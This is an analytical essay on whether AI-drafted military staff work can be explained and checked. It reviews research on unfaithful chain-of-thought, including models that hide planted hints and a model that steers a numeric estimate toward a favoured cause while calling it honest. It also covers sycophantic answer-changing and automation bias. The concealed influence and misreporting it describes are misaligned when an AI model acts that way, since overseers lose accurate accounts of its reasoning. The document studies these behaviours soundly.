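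In the 1942 memorandum, Lerch assumes that the drafter can explain his work. He tells the staff officer not to worry the chief with long explanations, and adds that a chief who wants one "will ask for it". The document can be short because the drafter works nearby and has the rest of the work in his head and files.

### What a defence requires

Suppose the page proposes crossing at the northern bridge, and the general asks why the division can't use the southern one. The major who wrote the page should be able to name his sources, such as Tuesday's engineering report. His explanation should also be faithful, meaning it names what actually led him to choose the northern bridge. If he chose it because he had heard that the general likes it, but gives load limits as his reason, he misleads the general even if what he says about the limits is true.

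The major also has to respond well to a challenge. He should stand by a sound answer if the general only expresses doubt, but drop it at once if the general produces a new photograph showing the northern bridge lying in the river. Three weeks later, he should be able to give an investigator much the same account of why the division crossed where it did.

### Why an explanation may not give the real reason

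A model generates an explanation the same way it generates the draft. If an officer asks for reasons after the model has finished, it produces reasons that fit the draft and the question. It has no written record of the original calculation to look up.

Many current models also write out some working, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Because this working comes first and feeds into the answer, it is more likely to be the real reasoning than an explanation written afterward. But something in the instructions can influence both the working and the answer without being mentioned in either.

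### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change. They set aside the questions on which the answer stayed the same, since the model has no reason to mention a hint that had no effect. For the rest, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the professor.

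Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option themselves and justify it with plausible reasons about the subject. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the explanations never mentioned the features that had swayed the answers.

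In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test on models that write long reasoning traces. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer can't take a long explanation as a sign of candor. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them in its traces less than 2 percent of the time.

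Young tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They answered 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint, and 10,276 answers changed to match the hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Some of the apparent improvement over Anthropic's results comes from an easier test, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent on Young's test. A second automatic method of judging the same answers put the overall figure at 82.6 percent.

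When the hint was a stolen answer key, the model's reasoning mentioned it 79.4 percent of the time. That fell to 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two hints are closer to staff work, which very often involves a senior person's opinion and an earlier draft.

Young also made a rough keyword count, in which about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A headquarters that saves only the answer therefore discards the more informative document.

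The hint can also come from outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models questions on which opinions differ, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models a clue to the user's preferences, such as the user's politics. Sometimes the clue was in the user's message, and sometimes a tool returned it, as happens when a model searches a mailbox. The researchers took the answers that matched the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

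In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, so the rates are not exact. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. A staff that connects a model to a shared drive of the general's emails creates the conditions in which Gema and colleagues found the least disclosure.

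### Influences that nobody planted

The newest commercial models often ignore planted hints, so planting hints is now a less informative test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences that come from the model's own preferences. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the causes.

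A model that ignored the bet would give an estimate favoring the good cause about half the time. Betley and colleagues' bias scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent. In one run, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Along the way, it described 48 million in its reasoning as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Gemini and some of the Qwen models more often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

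A military fuel estimate depends on a dozen assumptions about speed, terrain and losses, and a drafter can defend a range of values for each. If something in the file favours a low total, a language model can reach one by choosing values that are each reasonable on their own.

Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of the companies. They describe many of the biases as small, but they also found similar effects in more ordinary requests. For example, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the investment was in another company. A conflict of interest often came up in the reasoning, but rarely as something that had affected the figure.

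A model can also use one fact to justify opposite decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven somewhat older models on hiring, loans and university admissions, varying one detail at a time. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It called the same ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem in the rejection and acceptable in the approval, and did not give religion as a reason in either. The average effect was small, with applicants from minority religions approved 3.7 percentage points more often. But a commander who reads that a river 1.2 metres deep is "fordable with care" cannot tell from the text whether the model would have called the same river "unsuitable" if the file had contained a different email.

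A chief who receives a single proposal may also ask why the drafter rejected the alternatives. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested such answers from small open-weight models. The models chose among short profiles, mostly of films and people, and then named something a rejected profile lacked, such as a date of death. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

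When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one part of the experiment, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests that the stated reason had mattered. In two other parts, the difference was not statistically significant. If a model says it ruled out the southern bridge because the file gives no load limit, an officer should check the file for one before discussing the engineering.

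### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the standard in hint experiments is too strict. A model's calculation is spread over a vast number of small operations, so any account of it in words must leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

Researchers took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the reasoning had helped produce them even though it did not mention the hint. The researchers also generated many explanations of the same answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned the professor in at least one of sixteen attempts nearly 90 percent of the time. The other two models stayed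 below 50 percent, and for other kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that researchers have called too many explanations unfaithful. But the distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations doesn't help a signer much. A major who cites the load limit but not the general's preference for the northern bridge has also given an incomplete explanation, and he has left out what the general needed to know. Asking the model sixteen times would give the general sixteen accounts and no obvious way to choose among them.

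Running a model many times is a better way to find out what its recommendation depends on than asking it. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's runs disagree and which might change the conclusion. They asked models to predict the cruxes of a decision, then identified the actual ones from many runs. The predictions had little relation to the actual cruxes, and Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require the many runs. A staff could not reasonably ask a captain to write the same estimate thirty times, but it could have a model do so overnight and see which assumption separates the versions that recommend the northern bridge from those that recommend the southern one.

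### Challenging an answer without new evidence

A general who distrusts an answer often just says so. A competent drafter will then keep a right answer and may correct a wrong one. Some models, when challenged, are more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when a user disputed the answers of two small models, they abandoned correct answers 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time, and moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time.

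*Room to Reconsider* (2026) shows that whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right at first. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons under challenge, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge then changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, which is positive only if *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). With *c* at 12.5 percent and *k* at 41.8 percent, the challenge helps only if fewer than about 23 percent of the answers were right at first. A model with those rates that began with 80 right answers out of 100 would have about 49 after the challenge.

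Those rates don't hold for every model or every way of asking. When the small models in *Room to Reconsider* could write full replies, a challenge lowered estimated accuracy in only one setting. One model, Qwen3-4B, still changed 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence. A general who wants to test an answer should therefore let the model work the problem again rather than demand a yes or no.

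Large commercial models vary just as much. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without a single line of disagreement to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, the models that changed their answers in response to an opposing opinion were often not the ones that changed them in response to a doubt. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13.1 and 21.7, and Claude Opus 5's rate did not change in either case. Asking a model "Are you sure?" therefore does not show a headquarters how the model will respond when a colonel tells it the answer.

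Moral questions have no agreed answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in. Under four of the six polite challenges, 70 to 91 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies showed fresh calculations, compared with 15 percent when nobody challenged it. Most of these replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and after an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would have made the two models appear to have the same fault.

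Written working makes an answer more stable, whether or not the answer is right. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a complete and correct derivation as its earlier answer, a challenge had much less effect than when the earlier answer contained only the result. But a derivation with an error also made the model less likely to change its wrong answer. Even so, under two kinds of challenge, Sonnet 4.6 corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 percent of its replies and abandoned the sound one in only 6 and 4 percent, which is roughly what a signer wants from a drafter. The results might differ in ordinary use, because most of the models ran without the reasoning step that people often leave switched on.

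Models are more likely to give in when someone makes a real argument against their answer than when someone only doubts it. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested this on seven leading models. After a model answered an exam question correctly, the researchers showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned the right answer between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of the time. The argument's length made almost no difference on average, but every model gave way more often when the researchers presented the argument as the model's own.

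Training a model to be stubborn could make matters worse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to yield to mere disagreement can also weaken its ability to correct itself when it receives evidence. Such a model might keep recommending the northern bridge even after the general had supplied the photograph showing that it had collapsed.

### Whether a model can report its own internal states

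Officers would have more reason to trust a model's explanation if the model could observe its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this directly. The researchers identified the internal pattern that goes with a known concept, added it to a model's calculations, and asked the model about its internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed the addition and named the concept correctly, but the researchers call this capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

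Others doubt that the tests show even this much. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that adding such a pattern makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question, so a yes to "Did you detect an injected thought?" proves little. The paper still found a partial ability, which depended on where in the model the researchers intervened. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two kinds of earlier experiment. In one, separate programs that saw only the input text did as well as the models that were supposedly introspecting. In the other, the models could not reliably tell interference with their internal states from changes to the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show that models monitor themselves.

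A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results mixed. It describes one experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information unavailable to an outside observer. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Even the favourable results concern simple reports, such as naming an added concept. Explaining why a forty-page estimate recommends one bridge over another is much harder, and none of these experiments tested it.

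### People invent reasons too

The major may not know his own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. When the researchers asked whether the position could have influenced them, nearly all denied it. The position played much the same role here as the hint did in the hint experiment.

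Experiments on choice blindness went further and found that people sometimes defend choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, sometimes citing a feature that only that face had. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) secretly altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

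So a major can sincerely credit the load limit for a choice he made to please the general. A commander who trusts the major's account because people can introspect is relying on an ability that psychologists have found to be poor. However, the experiments mostly involved quick, low-stakes choices. An estimate takes days, and much of the reasoning consists of deliberate steps, such as telephoning the engineer. People probably remember those steps better than they know why they liked a pair of stockings.

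### Memory, notes and questions under penalty

The major's memory of the work is useful mainly because other people can check it. He may be wrong about why he preferred the northern bridge, but he knows that he telephoned the engineer at ten and that the engineer hesitated, and an investigator can ask the engineer. A model has no memory of an earlier session unless the software supplies its text. If an officer opens a new session and asks the model to defend last month's estimate, it answers fluently, but as a newcomer would after reading the file.

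The reasoning trace is the nearest thing a model has to a staff officer's notes. The model writes it before the answer, and Young's count suggests that it mentions more than the answer does. But companies often show users only a summary of the trace. Betley and colleagues found that summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's traces gave a more honest impression than the raw traces, partly because the summaries sometimes left out false claims of accuracy. A headquarters that wants to examine a draft later should also keep the exact prompt and model version.

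An officer who lies to an inquiry risks his career and possibly prosecution, and the questioner can check his story against documents and other witnesses, as the judges did with Warlimont's in 1948. A model runs no such risk, and it does not become evasive in a way an experienced questioner would notice.

A language model may also be too quick to blame its own reasoning. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to pick out a text by a teenage author, told them which text it was, and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, apparently mostly to describe its own reasoning. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as reports of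 what happened. An investigator therefore learns very little about an error from a model's apology.

He can, however, test a model in a way he could not test an officer. He can take the general's email out of the file and run the estimate again, fifty times if necessary, to see whether the recommendation changes. The major can't forget the email and start over. This experiment is better evidence of what influenced the draft than the model's own answer, and quite possibly better than the major's.

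### Checking a claim against its source

For most of what he signs, a commander needs to know whether a sentence is true, not why the drafter wrote it. If the estimate puts the bridge's limit at 70 tons and a link opens the engineers' report at the right page, an officer can check the figure in half a minute. If the report gives the same figure, the claim is as reliable as the engineers are, whether the model took the figure from the report or guessed it.

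Rastogi mentions two existing software tools that can help with this. ALCE scores a citation by whether the cited passage supports the statement. ContextCite traces which parts of the supplied text a model used to write the statement. An investigator who wants to know how an error got into the order may need the kind of tracing ContextCite does, but a signer can usually manage with a check like ALCE's.

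Links to sources also fit Lerch's memorandum better than explanations do. Lerch wanted to spare the chief "voluminous memoranda", and a model asked for its reasons can produce explanations without limit. Putting a source beside each figure in the staff's copy of the order gives the chief almost nothing more to read, and the chief's copy can remain a single clean page.

Links help only if reviewers open them, and they often don't. Links also support only what the draft states, so if the estimate leaves out a flood warning, the reviewer has no sentence about the flood to check. The source may also be out of date, so the major should know that the engineers visited on Tuesday and that it has rained since.

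Links to source documents are least useful for the judgments in an order. No document can establish that the risk at the northern bridge is acceptable, or that surprise is worth a day's delay. The officer who adopts the draft needs his own reasons for these judgments before he submits it, because the general will ask him to explain them. If he has to go back to the model to explain the choice of bridge, he has not finished the staff work.

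## Do people check a machine's draft as carefully as a colleague's?

People probably don't check a machine's draft quite as carefully as a colleague's. In the studies closest to staff work, reviewers changed machine-written drafts less than human ones, and in one study the machine's drafts had slightly more false statements than the human ones after review. But some of the machine's drafts needed less correction, so lighter editing doesn't always mean careless checking. Nobody appears to have run the test that would help a commander most, which would be to plant the same errors in two orders, tell the staff that a captain wrote one and a model wrote the other, and count the errors they find in each.

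### What a signer can tell from a human draft

A general may know little about fuel, but he often knows the major who wrote the fuel annex well. He can read the annex quickly if the major's last six were sound, but will have somebody redo the sums if the major got the tonnage wrong in March. The major may also hesitate as he hands over the paper, or say "roughly" about one figure and not the others.

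The writing can also show a signer which parts of the work need checking. An officer who did the work on the northern route and ran out of time on the southern one will usually write two solid pages about the first and a vague paragraph about the second. None of these cues is reliable, since some officers are confident and wrong and some good officers write badly, but they let a busy signer spend his ten minutes on the weakest part of the document.

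A language model can write as smoothly about the southern route as about the northern one, whether or not anyone gave it the fuel figures. The captains who planned with AI tools at Fort Polk call this problem "hidden confidence" in their writing for the Modern War Institute. They found invented control measures and wrong travel times in polished text. A headquarters can partly replace an author's track record by logging a model's errors for each type of annex, but it must restart the log when the model's version changes.

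In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, Champion (2025) gives the usual advice, which is that officers spot-check a model's products as they would a junior officer's. He imagines a major who gives a model a meeting transcript after 1800, checks the summary and slide it produces, and is finished by 1815. He also warns that the output can be flatly wrong and that it still carries the officer's name. But spot-checking a lieutenant's work is effective partly because his supervisor has some idea where to look. Without such cues, the check is closer to a random sample, and if one figure is wrong, a random tenth of the figures will include it only one time in ten.

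Readers may even mistakenly take readable prose as a sign that a person wrote it. In an experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. They found the model's text easier to read about 70 percent of the time, yet they tended to assume a person had written the more readable text.

Most people can't tell a machine's draft from a colleague's. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 4,600 participants in six experiments identified machine-written personal profiles with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, and training evaluators on other texts raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. People who often write with language models do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), these experts were highly accurate on 60 articles, half of them machine-written, while non-experts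 did about as well as chance. A commander therefore needs somebody to tell him which pages came from a model. Even an expert who recognises a model's style still has to check the draft for errors such as a wrong grid reference.

### What reviewers change and what they leave

Hospital doctors have a problem much like the commander's. They sign a summary of each patient's stay, often in a hurry, and the next doctor relies on it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 admissions, the physicians' original and one generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing where it came from. They changed 31.5 percent of the model's text and 44.8 percent of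 the physicians'.

The editors did not know the source of each draft, so their opinions of AI can't explain the gap. Either the model's drafts were better or they read as if they were. Senior doctors, who also did not know the source, then compared the edited versions and rated them about equal overall. The versions that began as the model's drafts were more complete. But the senior doctors judged the physicians' version freer of false or invented statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, and judged the reverse in only 19. Most of the differences were slight.

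Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that model drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more errors than they do now. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the seniors saw only the edited versions, and the model's drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. The tool also worked from summaries of summaries, a workaround that often muddled the order of events and that newer models no longer need.

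Editors don't seem to work harder when they are told that a machine wrote the draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the original abstract and some a version by GPT-4o, and the researchers told half of each group which it was. Editors who weren't told changed an average of 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the model's. Those who were told changed 248 and 211. The drop for the human abstracts was statistically significant, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to rewrite text they know a person wrote. The drop for the model's abstracts could easily be due to chance.

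Editors with doctorates were an exception, changing the model's abstracts more than the human ones when they weren't told the source. The experiment counted the characters editors changed, not the errors they found. Since a good abstract may need few changes, this count is a better measure of how willing editors were to accept a text than of how carefully they checked it.

Labels do affect what people think of a text. Hazra and colleagues describe a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators read identical passages of academic writing under different labels and preferred those labelled as human, even when the label was false. Together, the two studies suggest that a reader may think less of a draft because a machine wrote it but still not correct more of it.

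Part of the trouble may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version one sees. An officer writing an estimate from scratch has to decide what it should cover, while one reviewing a finished draft is more likely to check it for errors and may never notice that it omits floods. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary-care study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors who had access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer replies. In the study's examples, they corrected the substance but kept the model's pleasantries. A staff might likewise correct every figure in a model's estimate but keep its choice of topics.

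Experience probably helps reviewers catch errors in a machine's draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model drafts that found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is far too few for a general rule, but the finding may matter to headquarters, which tend to assign proofreading to the captain who arrived most recently.

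A draft can also change the reviewer's mind. For the 2023 paper *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The model is now old and the topic was far from military planning, but the result is a problem for the adopting officer, who needs his own reasons for recommending the northern bridge. If he reads the model's estimate before forming a view, he may take on the model's view and sincerely defend it. Writing down his own recommendation first, even in two lines, would give him something to compare the estimate with.

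### Automation bias in national-security decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings made them worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

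The main experiments on this question in a military setting involve aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. People had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

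People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after an AI recommendation about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a little background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had identified none of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had identified them all. This fits the worry about officers who use a model outside their own field, though changing an answer was sometimes right.

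In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI disagreed with the person, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These figures understate the risk when the AI is wrong, because it was right in many of those rounds. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences in skill and background.

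Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer in about 45 percent of the rounds even though the AI had offered the right one. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, whether it was human or AI, with little difference between the two. This is encouraging for a headquarters that tests its tools and tells people the results.

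The experiment is much less informative about drafts, because each person chose between two answers instead of reviewing a page of text. It measured errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not mention it. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and they took the survey for very little course credit. Perhaps most important, everyone gave an answer before seeing the recommendation. A reviewer who receives a finished estimate usually sees the machine's answer first, so he may be easier to mislead than the cadets were.

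### How much a careful reader can catch

Even a very good reviewer will usually miss something in a draft with many errors. Suppose an order contains 12 errors and the reviewer has a 0.9 probability of catching each, independently of the others. He will catch all 12 about 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²) and miss 1.2 errors on average. If a second reviewer of the same quality works independently, the probability that at least one of them catches a given error rises to 0.99, and together they catch all 12 about 89 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if both reviewers trust the same paragraph because it is well written.

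Longer drafts are harder to check. The summaries in the Army staff college exercise grew from roughly three pages to roughly 20 when a model wrote them. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, three pages take about 6 minutes to read and 20 take about 42. An officer with 15 minutes would get through about seven of the 20 pages, without opening any sources. Weist, who described the exercise in Small Wars Journal, warns that officers under time pressure may accept such products uncritically.

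Using a language model saves drafting time but adds some reviewing time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Doctors who corrected a model's draft finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than doctors who wrote their own, a difference that could be due to chance. They took longer on referrals. A headquarters that expects to save hours may be assuming that its officers will check drafts less than these doctors did.

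### Officers who signed what they knew was untrue

These reviewers should be compared with real commanders, who may not read everything they sign. Wong and Gerras, both professors at the US Army War College, found in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that untruthfulness was surprisingly common in the US military and that the institution encouraged much of it. They drew their evidence from discussion groups of officers across the Army, according to Allen in *Army's paradox*, and blamed the overwhelming number of requirements for driving people to falsify reports.

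Many of the lies were small. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, Wong and Gerras mention lying to get through the checkout procedure when leaving a post, recording a false weight on a trusted sergeant's evaluation, and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. Leaders had become "ethically numb", in a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*. Chief Warrant Officer Cory Mcdonald, who made a video about the study for the Center for Army Leadership, says it argues that an officer's signature is in many cases no longer associated with honour and integrity.

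Discussion groups can show that a practice exists and how people excuse it, but not what share of signatures are false. These officers also knew that a statement was untrue, which is morally different from signing an annex without reading it. Still, the study casts serious doubt on the view that language models will spoil a system in which a signature reliably meant that the signer stood behind the words. Lerch's test is whether the officer would stake his reputation on the paper, but many officers had evidently learned that nobody would hold them to that on routine paperwork.

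Language models could make false reporting more or less common. If officers lie because they have more reports to write than they have time for, a tool that helps them draft honest reports quickly removes some of the motive. But a drafting tool does not give a unit more time to train. An officer whose soldiers missed the training can use a model to write a convincing report of it with less effort, and his superior can have a model summarise the report instead of reading it.

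### Whether a model makes fewer errors than a tired staff

A commander might reasonably accept weaker checking if the drafts were better. Staff officers write orders at three in the morning, and Champion points out that a model does not get tired. The captains at Fort Polk said their tool extracted tasks from the division's order with fewer errors than an officer scanning it by hand, though they gave no figures. In the emergency department audit, the model's drafts had six omissions. Six doctors wrote notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the model's draft.

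The signer cares about the number of errors left after review. If a draft has *n* errors and the reviewer catches each with probability *p*, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) remain. Suppose a tired staff's order has 12 errors and the reviewer catches 90 percent, leaving 1.2. If a model's order has only 3 errors and he checks it just as carefully, he leaves 0.3. But if he relaxes and catches only 60 percent, he leaves 1.2, as many as in the staff's order. These figures are invented, but people do relax in this way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

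So a better model can make its reviewer less attentive. An army should still prefer the better model if its drafts contain few enough errors to outweigh the loss of attention. To judge this, the army needs to measure both the errors in the raw drafts and how many of them reviewers catch.

### What improves checking

A reviewer checks best when he has to reach his own answer. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs against automation bias promote critical engagement and independent verification. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a fuel annex, an officer should work out the total from the distances and vehicle numbers before he looks at the model's total. He can't do this for every figure, so the headquarters has to decide which figures could stop the division if they were wrong.

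The reviewer should also know the subject. The captains at Fort Polk recommend naming a validator for each class of product, so that the engineer checks the bridges and the fire support officer checks the artillery timings. This is sensible, but they did not test it against any other arrangement.

Labelling has a weaker record. In a study by Hazra and colleagues, reviewers accepted 77.3 percent of the model's abstracts when the editors were told the source and 70.6 percent when the editors were not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Citations look more promising, and the New York hospitals added them to their tool after the trial, but Small and colleagues do not report whether doctors now catch more errors.

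Another approach is to have an officer write the estimate and the model check it for mistakes. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* proposes this for medical notes, partly because doctors do not reliably catch transcription errors and may lose their skills if they only review. The officer then has to think through the problem, and the general can still tell from his uneven prose where the work is weak. This gives up most of the time the model would have saved, so a headquarters would probably reserve it for the commander's intent and the riskiest annexes.

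A headquarters can limit the length of the model's drafts. If a summary used to fit on three pages, the staff can ask the model for three. To measure how well reviewers check drafts, the chief of staff can slip a few known errors into exercise drafts, tell the reviewers afterwards, and record how many they found. Within a few months, he would know what share of the errors each staff section caught and whether that share fell as the officers got used to the model.

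## What have courts done with people who sign text written by a clerk or a machine?

US courts have mostly held the signer responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the text. They have fined lawyers for signing briefs that cited invented cases, including lawyers who did not know a colleague had used a language model. Judges who issued orders with similar errors have had to replace them and explain themselves in public.

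Courts are a useful comparison because much of their paperwork is, in effect, completed staff work. A junior lawyer drafts a brief that a partner signs, and a law clerk, often a recent graduate, drafts an opinion that the judge issues. The documents are usually public, so outsiders can find out who wrote a bad one, who signed it and what happened to each of them.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

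In civil cases in US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each brief or motion. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies that he has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports his case. Courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so an honest belief in it is not enough.

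The standard for lawyers is stricter than the one in Lerch's memorandum, in which the chief makes the drafter's views his own just by signing. By signing, a lawyer also certifies that he did work on the brief beforehand. If he did none, his certification is false even if the brief is correct.

The leading case on the signer's duty is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore, the lawyer for a man who said his film script had been stolen, signed papers claiming that the defendants had forged his client's signature. The trial judge found that LeFlore had not properly investigated the forgery claim and imposed a $100,000 penalty, which the judge eventually split between LeFlore and his law firm.

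The justices ruled eight to one that the judge could punish only LeFlore, because the rule referred to the person who signed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a signer cannot leave it to "some trusted subordinate" to check that a paper is sound. By signing, the lawyer represents that he has applied his own judgment. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought a firm that might have to pay would supervise its lawyers better, and that this need not make the signer less careful.

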